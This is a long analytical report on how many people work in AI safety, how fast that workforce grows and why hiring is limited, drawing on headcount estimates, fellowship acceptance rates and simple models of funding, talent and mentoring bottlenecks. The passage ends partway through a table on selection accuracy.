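# The size of the AI safety workforce and the limits on hiring

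## What a hiring bottleneck is, and who the AI safety workforce are

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system that its developers cannot control or one that helps somebody build a weapon. The AI safety workforce consists of the people whose main job is to reduce these risks. For more than a decade, employers, donors and job-seekers have disagreed about why the workforce is not larger. Some blame a lack of money, some a lack of able people, and some a lack of managers to put them to work.

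Technical safety work is research and engineering on AI systems themselves. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Governance work is research, advice, advocacy and administration concerned with rules and institutions for AI. The workforce also includes generalists, who lead organisations or run operations, training programmes and recruitment. The usual unit for counting these workers is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is the amount of work one person does full-time, so five professors who each spend one day a week on the subject count as one FTE.

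### Employers and the route in

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, employ safety staff alongside the people who build the models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits include research organisations such as Apollo Research, think tanks and training programmes, and many depend on grants. Universities host research groups, usually on fixed pay scales. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models and advise officials. Funders also employ a few grantmakers, who find, evaluate and recommend projects. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, Żurek (2026) says Coefficient Giving likely supplies well over half of the philanthropic money.

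Researchers typically start by applying to a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term placement, usually with a mentor. MATS and Astra are two of the better-known programmes. A fellow who does well gets a job, and after some years may become a research lead, who sets a research direction and supervises others. Some instead become research managers, who keep researchers productive through planning and feedback, without necessarily choosing the direction. Żurek calls fellowships the default way for researchers to enter the field, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows to finish in 2026.

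The route serves other people less well. Fellowships select for research skill, so a generalist's best chance of a first job is often a personal connection. Governance jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or living in Washington or Brussels. The route also depends on the people it produces, because every fellow and new employee needs a mentor, and most mentors have spent years in the field.

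### Two meanings of "shortage"

To an economist, a shortage exists when employers want more workers than they can get at the going wage. Rising wages should end it. Deloitte's *Where's the labor shortage?* quotes Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, responding to employers who complained of a shortage: "If you're not raising wages, then it just sounds like whining." The Economic Policy Institute's *Why is real wage growth anemic?* uses wages to test for a shortage. If certain skills are scarce, firms will poach the people who have them, and those people's pay will rise faster than other workers'.

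People in AI safety usually mean instead that too few candidates meet the bar. A job with 500 applicants can be "hard to fill" in this sense. Żurek has heard anecdotally from employers that openings for generalists attract hundreds of applications, almost none of them good enough.

The problem with this second meaning is that employers change their requirements depending on how many applicants they have. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* cites research by Alicia Sasser Modestino and colleagues on the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. They found that higher unemployment by itself explained up to a quarter of the rise in the skills that job advertisements demanded between 2007 and 2010. Employers relaxed some of these demands when applicants became scarcer.

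Behar (2019), in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, wanted to reserve the phrase "talent constrained" for organisations that cannot find the people they need "despite offering competitive compensation". On this view, a nonprofit that pays far below the market and fails to hire has a pay problem and possibly a funding problem. Low pay also deters experienced people more than it deters graduates, because experienced people have better-paid alternatives and more often have mortgages and children.

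However, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) gave reasons why raising pay helps less than one would expect. Suppose ten employees earn $100,000 each and the organisation must offer $110,000 to attract an eleventh. If it must then raise everyone's pay to be fair, the new person costs $210,000 a year. Training also takes years, and many of the people the field wants care less than most about salary. In *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, Naik (2014) had already judged this concern for equal pay to be one of the two most convincing explanations of why organisations with money fail to hire, along with irrationality among funders. Neither is unavoidable, so Behar's objection still applies to any employer that has not tried paying more.

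A third definition, from 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), compares money with people directly. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement supplied much of AI safety's early funding. By this definition, a cause is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. To illustrate this, 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions.

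This is close to the idea of a binding constraint, which is the only input whose increase would raise output now.

### A model with three capacities

A small model shows how the complaints fit together. Let M be the number of posts that the available money can pay for, Q the number of qualified people who want them, and S the number of new people whom existing staff can supervise. The number of hires H is then the smallest of the three:

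H = min(M, Q, S)

A hypothetical field has money for 60 new posts and gets 500 applicants, 40 of whom are good enough. Its five managers each have time for five new people, so S is 25 and the field hires 25 people. It rejects 475 applicants, including 15 who were good enough. That leaves 35 posts empty and, at $150,000 a post, $5.25 million unspent. A rejected applicant, a donor with unspent money and a director with vacancies would each describe this field accurately, but they would probably disagree about what is wrong with it.

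The competing diagnoses differ in what they predict about one more unit of each input.

| Diagnosis | M | Q | S | Hires | One more salary | One more qualified junior | One more manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | 20 | 40 | 25 | 20 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Talent | 60 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Management | 60 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

If the new manager's salary comes out of the same budget, the last entry in the funding row changes from zero to a loss of one hire. An additional applicant who does not meet the bar adds no hires in any row, so a real talent shortage does not help most job-seekers. 80,000 Hours estimated that employers typically accept 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an employer that accepted three times the usual rate would reject at least 70%.

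Constraints also change as people act on them. In the bottom row, three more managers raise S to 40, which equals Q. After that, adding a fourth manager or another qualified junior has no effect unless the field adds both.

The model leaves out at least three things that matter. One is that money and people are in separate organisations. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference article on the movement's online forum, describes two hypothetical organisations of ten staff each. The first has $5 million a year but has searched for staff for a year without success. The second has suitable people asking for work but only enough money for its present costs. Together they have both money and candidates, but neither grows unless a grantmaker notices the second one.

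Another omission is the effect of S on Q. Suppose that 40 of the 500 applicants could work independently from the start, and 120 could do the job with weekly guidance. An employer with few managers will consider only the 40 and report a lack of talent, although more managers would raise the number of usable candidates to 120. This seems to happen in practice. Żurek describes interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers. He concluded that organisations select for people who need little supervision because experienced researchers are scarce.

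The last factor is time. Money can train researchers and managers over ten years but mostly not over six months, so the three capacities partly overlap only in the long run. Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, said in the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) that the gaps between resources widen as the time available shrinks. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have more reason to care which constraint is binding today.

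Employers' own reports are therefore weak evidence. Wildeford (2024), discussing his post *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*, guessed that most research organisations would name funding, talent or management as their constraint. He agreed with a commenter that a lack of projects likely to have any real effect probably holds back more organisations than say so. Leaders surveyed about the value of a recent hire often put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but they were valuing someone their organisation had already found, tested and trained. 80,000 Hours conceded that an organisation can value its last hire that highly and still have good reason not to open another hiring round.

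### How the diagnosis changed

Much of the early argument concerned effective altruism as a whole, with AI safety as one of several examples. At first, money was clearly short. When 80,000 Hours began, around 2012, it paid its staff about £15,000 a year. Todd recalled in the podcast with Koehler and colleagues that another $100,000 would have covered four salaries.

By 2015 large donors had arrived, and 80,000 Hours now argued that most of the movement's causes, including AI safety, lacked people more than money. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Other wealthy donors were interested but thought there were too few researchers. Open Philanthropy was granting tens of millions of dollars a year across all its causes and might eventually give away $8 billion, while the number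 of researchers was not about to grow on a similar scale. Funding for AI safety did grow as predicted. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects older estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruist sources alone in 2019.

Many readers took the slogan "talent-constrained" to mean that any able graduate could find work, which the argument behind it did not support. In 2018, 80,000 Hours dropped the general phrase and instead named the specific kinds of people who were needed. For AI, these included machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the safety problem, people able to run a small nonprofit, and policy experts suited to influential government posts. 80,000 Hours added that within a couple of years some jobs had gone from hard to fill to so popular that employers could not tell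 the best applicants apart.

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), published by a pseudonymous applicant that February, lists 20 applications to organisations concerned with the long-term future or with building the effective altruism (EA) movement, and the hours each one took. Applying for a research scholarship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours, and applying for a chief of staff post took 32. Together, the applications took seven or eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students. One person's record is weak evidence about a job market, but one of the 20 posts was a research analyst job at Open Philanthropy, and the employer's side of that hiring round is also public.

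Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, reported that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. Open Philanthropy gave 12 people a three-month trial and hired five in all, one of them without a trial. It usually could not judge a person's fit until about two months in. Muehlhauser blamed his own organisation's weak ability to "assess and deploy" people, since the work was ill-defined and training materials hardly existed. Todd gave a different explanation in the podcast with Koehler and colleagues, saying that a foundation with billions of dollars would have hired more of the 12 if they had been able to start producing at once. The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage of candidates who need no training limits hiring mainly when the employer cannot train people.

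Two days after Muehlhauser, Alfrink (2019) extended the point from people to projects in *EA is vetting-constrained*. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could put unused money and people to work if grantmakers had time to vet them. He described one that approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which repeatedly postponed its decision and said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. Grantmakers who replied only partly agreed. One fund manager had received fewer applications than she expected and had time to spare for vetting. She thought the real shortage was of mentoring and active outreach. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said that the easy grants were gone and that the remaining projects needed advice or refocusing as well as vetting. Another commenter thought the tightest limit was the time of senior people with expertise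 and good judgement, whom grantmakers had to consult.

That same week, Kulveit (2019), in *What to do with people?*, asked why the movement had no use for large numbers of willing people, and proposed that it build layered structures that leaders could delegate to. He quoted the grantmaker Nick Beckstead, who did not think 2,000 people should be working on AI strategy or technical AI safety. Seven years later, fellowships alone graduate that many people in a year.

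In *Collection of constraints in EA*, Agarwalla (2020) listed posts in which people identified networks, vetting, coordination and aversion to risk as constraints on effective altruism. Todd, speaking with Koehler and colleagues, said the shortage was first of money, then of talented people in general, then of specific skills and the organisational capacity to find, train and manage newcomers. He explained that money and certain kinds of labour complement each other. The more money there is, the more an additional grantmaker, manager or founder is worth, because each of them uses money to put other people to work.

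In 2021, when investment gains increased donors' wealth, people applied the same reasoning to AI safety. *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) looked for the bottleneck in training, vetting, research programmes and research groups rather than in talent, though its author was an outsider to both funding and management. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* described plenty of potential junior researchers, growing funds and too few senior people. In 2023 a founder of Apollo Research argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent, but acknowledged that someone who had just started such an organisation would naturally think so.

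## How many people work on AI safety, and how fast the number grows

About 1,100 full-time equivalents were working on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed count so far. Looser definitions give a few thousand people. Stephen McAleese, who publishes on the field's online forums, made the count, and most other estimates either use his figures or dispute them. No one seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. His figures are enough to show that the field is small, but they are poor evidence of how fast it grows, because different methods give annual growth from about 15% to 40% for the same three years.

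### McAleese's two counts

McAleese first counted the AI safety workforce in 2022. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He counted only researchers, but included engineers and analysts in that term.

He listed organisations and found 20 that did technical work. For each one, he made a low, a middle and a high estimate of the number of researchers. He preferred to use a web page naming the staff. If there wasn't one, he asked people who worked there, looked at who had written the organisation's publications, or used LinkedIn. To catch people outside these organisations, he looked up everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. This added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. In total, he estimated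 about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

Readers then disputed individual entries, and he changed many of them. He lowered his middle estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, from 10 to 5 and then to 4. One reader thought the non-technical total should be closer to 55.

In September 2025 McAleese repeated the exercise. He found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and research output, and where only some of an organisation's people worked on safety, he guessed the fraction. He describes the figures as intuitive guesses. The technical list had 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, and the non-technical list had 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. An earlier version of the technical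 list had 620 FTEs and included one organisation twice.

More than half of the technical organisations had five or fewer FTEs. The largest included the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with 31. McAleese also listed 25 non-technical staff at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office, and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together these three government bodies had 135 FTEs, about an eighth of the field.

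Finally, he added up the FTEs for each year since 2010 and fitted curves to the results. An exponential curve fitted the technical workforce best, with growth of 21% a year. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year. For non-technical work, a straight line fitted well, and he reported growth of about 30% a year.

### Why the growth rates disagree

A simpler way to get a growth rate is to compare the two totals. If a workforce goes from N₀ to N₁ in t years, its average annual growth is

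g = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/t) − 1

The total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year. Technical work grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and non-technical work grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. All three rates are well above those McAleese got from his curves.

Much of the gap comes from how McAleese estimated the size of each organisation in earlier years, which he needed to draw a growth curve but did not have complete data for. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown by the same number of people every year since its founding, so one with ten people after ten years had gained one a year. This gave growth of 28% a year for technical researchers. In 2025 he assumed instead that each organisation had always had its present size. His data therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agrees that this is probably too high.

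Under the 2025 assumption, each organisation's headcount stays constant. If a company expanded its safety team from 10 people to 40, the data would show 40 throughout. The total rises only when somebody founds a new organisation, so the fitted curve leaves out growth from hiring at existing organisations.

The last column of the table below shows how much this matters. It compares the 2025 total with the combined 2025 size of the organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022.

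| Workforce | Comparing the two counts | McAleese's fit, 2010–2025 | Present sizes projected back to 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 300 → 600, 26% a year | 21% a year | 400 → 610, 15% a year |
| Non-technical | 100 → 500, 71% a year | about 30% a year | 295 → 490, 18% a year |
| Total | 400 → 1,100, 40% a year | none given | 695 → 1,100, 17% a year |

The right-hand column is almost certainly too low, because many of these organisations hired people after 2022. The 30% figure for non-technical work is also a poor guide to growth in 2025, because it is an average over 15 years. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises.

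The left-hand column is probably too high, at least for non-technical work, because the first count covered researchers, whereas the second also included advocacy groups and government offices. McAleese also counted some of the same organisations more generously the second time. His figure for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 FTEs in 2022 to 25 in 2025, an apparent growth rate of 84% a year. However, someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to the risks of advanced AI, which would mean about six people and growth of 14% a year.

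For technical work, one error overstates growth and another understates it. About 39 of the organisations on the 2025 list existed by 2022, nearly twice as many as McAleese listed at the time, so part of the increase comes from better coverage. But the first count included about 80 people in the catch-all row, and the second had no such row. Without them, technical FTEs grew from about 220 to 600, or 40% a year. It is not clear which error is larger.

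McAleese's 2022 model implied 484 technical FTEs in 2025, but he found 604. Growth may have sped up, but a wider search could also explain the difference.

Growth of 20 to 30% a year seems the most defensible estimate for technical work. Definitions of non-technical work changed too much to support any estimate. If the whole field grew at 20 to 30% a year after September 2025, it would have about 1,400 to 1,500 FTEs in December 2026 by McAleese's definition.

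Growth of 20 to 30% on a base of 600 adds 120 to 180 technical posts a year, while Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows to finish in 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because employers also replace people who leave, some fellows complete more than one programme, and others find work outside the organisations McAleese listed. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten to one, which suggests that something other than the supply of people who have finished a fellowship limits the number of posts.

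### Who is missing

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI raised the most basic objection, that McAleese was counting people at AI safety organisations when many people do safety work elsewhere, especially in universities. McAleese agreed. He gave the example of someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count does not include her, even as half an FTE. The critic also said that some academics work almost entirely on safety without using the label, that many Chinese groups were missing, and that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 listed.

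Some counts are too high, including the one for the Leverhulme Centre, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety. The critic expected the omissions to be larger than these overcounts.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if each count misses people who turn up in the next one, the true number of technical researchers is probably 50 to 100% higher than the current count, which would make it 900 to 1,200.

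This argument is weaker than it looks, because only one of the two causes McAleese gave for the higher figures supports it. The first cause was the switch from straight-line growth to constant size, which raises the figure for every past year even if no more researchers are found. The second was that he had found more organisations. This does support the argument, but some of their staff were probably already counted in the 2022 catch-all row, so an undercount of 50 to 100% is better treated as a possibility than as an estimate.

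The largest quantified discrepancy is in the counts for frontier AI companies. McAleese's technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so small, and another comment put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more people. McAleese had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have missed recent growth and the many employees who work on safety some of the time.

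Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her total as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. The summary puts roughly 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

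McAleese's technical total for the same companies is 85, and his non-technical list adds 10 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for a total of 105. Six months of hiring cannot plausibly account for most of the difference between that and Olson's 373. More likely, the two counted different jobs. "Safety" at a company can mean alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, enforcing rules against abusive users, or writing policy. Mentat notes that Olson did not disclose her method and that her definition is unclear. Her total might include both people who test whether a model would help build a biological weapon, who belong in the AI safety workforce, and people who remove spam accounts, who do not.

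Replacing McAleese's company count with Olson's would raise McAleese's total from 1,100 to about 1,370, so even a large error in that count would not bring the total to several thousand. An estimate that high would have to include many more people in universities, or in organisations that do not use the safety label.

Workforce counts can also easily leave out fellows, although the definition of an FTE does not require a permanent job. If 2,000 to 2,500 people each spent three months of 2026 in a full-time technical fellowship, they would supply 500 to 625 FTEs, about the same as McAleese's figure for the entire technical workforce in 2025. This overstates their contribution, because many fellows are learning rather than producing work and some programmes are part-time. Even so, counting fellows as workers could raise an estimate for 2026 by several hundred FTEs.

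### Estimates by other methods

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 FTEs worked directly on preventing an AI-related catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It reached this figure by combining three estimates:

- AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, suggested 196 technical and 151 governance FTEs.
- A method adapted from Gavin Leech, which counts a share of academic computer science as relevant, gave 580 and 100.
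- McAleese's 2022 figures, slightly reclassified, gave 267 and 81.

The geometric means are about 310 and 110. Their sum is close to McAleese's total of 400, but this isn't independent support, because his numbers are one of the three inputs. The second input is more informative because it includes academics, which roughly triples the technical figure from the first. Its confidence interval ran from 125 to 1,848, which shows how little anyone knew about the number of academics.

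80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400, and said the change came from a better method rather than more researchers. This increase of a third is larger than a year of growth at any of McAleese's fitted rates. A trend calculated from two estimates made in different years may therefore reflect a change in method rather than growth in the workforce.

80,000 Hours also guessed that another 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as operations, but the interval was 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is almost uninformative. The lack of a reliable figure matters for generalists, whose work the 2022 counts mostly left out.

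Benjamin Todd's estimates changed even more. On Twitter in 2022, he estimated that there were about ten technical safety groups with ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. Later that year he put the number at 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low. He said the first figure was off the top of his head and had missed a year of growth.

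The broadest recent estimate is in Qureshi (2026), *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February article for 80,000 Hours, which says that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that McAleese's 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly call their work "AI safety". That is a fair reason to expect a higher number, but the article shows no calculation, and "a few thousand" could mean twice McAleese's figure or four times it. The estimate also refers to people rather than FTEs.

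Counting publications avoids having to decide which organisations count as AI safety organisations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to check whether each paper was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 (45%) matched only safety keywords.

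If safety's share of authors is the same as its share of papers, about 9,000 authors wrote on safety. Most of them are probably not part of the safety workforce, since one co-authored paper is enough to be counted. But if each spent a tenth of their time on safety, together they would supply 900 FTEs, more than McAleese's whole technical count. The one-tenth is only an illustration. No source here measures the true fraction, which is probably the most important unknown in estimating the size of the field.

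*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also suggests that universities do a larger share of safety research than McAleese's list of safety organisations implies. It counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability and companies produced 255, which gives universities 63% of the combined total. University groups have only about 130 of the 600 technical FTEs on McAleese's list. The comparison is loose because the 63% covers only universities and companies, "reliability" includes work unrelated to severe risks, and companies keep much of their research private.

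The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than headcounts have. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the conferences and journals it covers accepted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, an average increase of 107% a year. The total number of papers they accepted roughly tripled over the same period, while the share on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of authors explains nearly all of the long-run growth in papers across computer science. The number of papers per author rose only modestly, even between 2022 and 2025, when AI writing tools spread. If AI safety is like the rest of computer science, the number of people writing safety papers has grown almost as fast as the number of papers.

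The most likely explanation for the difference between this and the 20 to 30% growth in dedicated staff is that most of the new authors are machine-learning researchers who took up a safety topic alongside other work. Making a chatbot follow instructions and resist manipulation is now a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, where commercial and safety work overlap most.

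Governance has no equivalent series, but McAleese counted the people who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar. The number rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, or at least 88% a year. People choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase will be existing policy researchers adding a fashionable term.

### Compared with the people who build AI

Estimates of how many people work on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful, depend even more on who is counted. In 2022 Todd put the number at more than 100,000. McAleese thought it was far lower, because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art.

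The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has since estimated the size of a broad version of this workforce. It trained a classifier to recognise job advertisements for people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States held such jobs in March 2026. Employers posted 331,445 advertisements for these roles in 2025.

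The United States therefore has more than 450 AI developers for every safety FTE that McAleese found worldwide. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance that most people in AI safety worry about, because CSET's total includes people who do little to bring dangerous AI closer, such as an engineer who adapts an existing model for an insurance company. The total must also include some safety researchers, since they train and fine-tune models too.

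By Olson's count, the four companies had about 28 other employees for each person working on safety. The others include lawyers, salespeople and recruiters, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is lower than 28 to 1, but nobody outside the companies can say how much lower.

The companies have grown far faster than McAleese's count. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February of that year to 770. Palazzolo, also in The Information, put Anthropic at around 3,000 in May 2026, a tenfold increase in less than two and a half years, or about 160% a year. A growing share of these employees presumably sell and support products, so capabilities research has probably grown more slowly than the companies. One reader of McAleese's 2025 count guessed that the capabilities field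 was growing by 30 to 40% a year, partly because the number of machine-learning papers had been doubling about every two years, or growing by 41% a year.

If that guess is right, dedicated safety staff have been falling slightly behind. But safety's share of accepted papers rose about thirteenfold in five years, which suggests the opposite. Both could be true if capabilities researchers increasingly do some safety work. Whether that makes up for slow growth in the dedicated workforce depends on how much of their safety work addresses severe risks, which a keyword search cannot determine.

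The main estimates differ first in whom they include:

| Estimate | Date | Who or what it counts | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese | 2022 | Researchers reducing existential risk from AI, in FTEs | List of organisations, plus people found through a research forum | 300 technical, 100 non-technical |
| Todd | 2022 | Technical safety researchers | Personal judgement | 300 |
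| 80,000 Hours | December 2022 | FTEs working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe | Geometric mean of three estimates | 400 (200 to 1,000) |
| McAleese | September 2025 | FTEs at AI safety organisations | List of organisations and staff estimates | 600 technical, 500 non-technical |
| Qureshi | February 2026 | People focused on the most important AI risks | Judgement, no calculation shown | A few thousand |
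| Olson | March 2026 | Safety staff at four frontier AI companies | Columnist's tally, method undisclosed | About 373 |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* | 2025 | Authors of safety or ethics papers | Keywords, then a language model | 20,690 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2025 | Safety papers accepted in the year | Classification of accepted papers | 1,282 papers |
| CSET | March 2026 | AI development workers in the United States | Classifier and employee profiles | About 519,000 |

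## Why so many entry-level applicants are turned away

Most people who want to join this workforce fail at the first step, getting into a fellowship. MATS received applications from 2,203 people for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, or 5.7%. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an automated screen passed 1,991 people, and a scored review of their experience and skills cut that number to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. The mentors assessed 519 of them further, with a work test, an interview or some other method, and ranked 189. Of those, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

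Other programmes are at least as selective. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts acceptance rates at many programmes at 1 to 5%. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats estimates of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which had more than 2,000 applications. Żurek found rates below 3% at many fellowships, in research she had not yet published. Operations jobs are no easier to get. MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for them, according to Ryan Kidd, who speaks for the organisation.

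These rates depend on what counts as an application. Kidd, in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, says MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for the summer 2025 cohort, which had 98 fellows. That is an acceptance rate of 6.7%, so the 4.3% figure probably includes people who never finished applying. Completed applications have since risen by half, to 2,210, but MATS also added places, so it has not become clearly harder to enter since summer 2025.

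Applications take up a lot of the applicants' time too. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a MATS application that took 22 hours and ended in rejection after a work test. If each of the 804 finalists in summer 2026 spent that long, together they put in about nine years of full-time work.

### How many fellows could find jobs

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows to finish in 2026, and they will then need jobs. Nobody publishes a count of openings, so the table below gives bounds on the number. It starts from McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, or from twice that in case he missed half the field. The growth rates come from the range discussed earlier, and the departure rates are assumptions. Both columns assume that every opening goes to a recent fellow, which overstates their chances of being hired.

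| | Cautious | Generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical workforce at the start | 600 | 1,200 |
| New posts in a year | 150 (25% growth) | 480 (40% growth) |
| Replacements for people who leave | 60 (10% leave) | 180 (15% leave) |
| Total openings | 210 | 660 |
| Fellows looking for work | 2,500 | 1,780 |
| Openings per 100 fellows | 8 | 37 |

The generous column is based on 2,000 fellows, 11% of whom would go on to another fellowship if past figures hold. Nearly two thirds of the rest would still not find a technical safety job within the year.

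The real surplus may be smaller, because Żurek's total probably includes people who are not looking for a job yet. MATS planned cohorts of about 120 for 2026, and some well-known programmes are much smaller (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time). It is therefore hard to reach 2,000 without counting part-time schemes such as SPAR, a remote programme without stipends that took about 300 people in one round. Many of its participants presumably still have a degree to finish or a job to go back to.

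### Why programmes leave places empty

Żurek found that many fellowships, including at least a few for governance, accept fewer people than they have capacity for, despite the large number of applicants.

A training programme might turn applicants away even when it has places left. In a comment on Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a staff member at ML4Good, which runs training camps, gave the example of a programme that receives 100 applications, finds that 15 pass an absolute standard, and runs with 15 participants although it has room for 25. The commenter's rough impression was that the best three participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, the programme loses little by leaving the last ten places empty.

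Kidd says MATS is selective because mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS does not pay its mentors, they choose their own fellows, and the best mentors will work only with the best applicants. A programme in this position can have spare desks and stipends but no mentor willing to supervise the next applicant.

MATS turns away prospective mentors as well as applicants. For winter 2024–25, according to MATS, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but it expected to take 80 fellows. For the summer 2025 cohort, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part. Plenty of people are therefore willing to mentor, but MATS may lack mentors who meet its standard, which is based partly on expert opinion of their research directions. In winter 2024–25 it also lacked the capacity to support everyone who volunteered to mentor.

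Poor screening is a third possible explanation. Żurek points out that some programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each. Inaccurate screening alone could lead a programme to fill its places with the wrong people, but combined with an absolute standard it can leave places empty. Suppose a programme wants fellows who will perform at least one standard deviation above the average applicant, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. An applicant who scores two standard deviations above average can be expected to perform only one above, so the programme has to set its cutoff at two. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 159 are good enough but only 23 score high enough. A programme with 40 places would leave 17 empty and reject well over a hundred people who could have filled them.

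The explanations can therefore both be true. Programmes have a reason to set a high standard because mentors are scarce, and because screening is weak, that standard excludes far more people than it needs to.

### How often selection misses the best applicants

Weak screening matters even when a programme fills all its places. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 60 places, so that the programme accepts 3%, and the correlation between assessment and later performance is again 0.5. Let X be an applicant's score and Y their later performance, both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. The top 3% begins at 1.88, and

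P(Y > 1.88 | X > 1.88) ≈ 0.20

The programme admits about 12 of the 60 people who would have performed best, and rejects the other 48.

| Places | Correlation | Number of the best 60 admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.3 | 6 |
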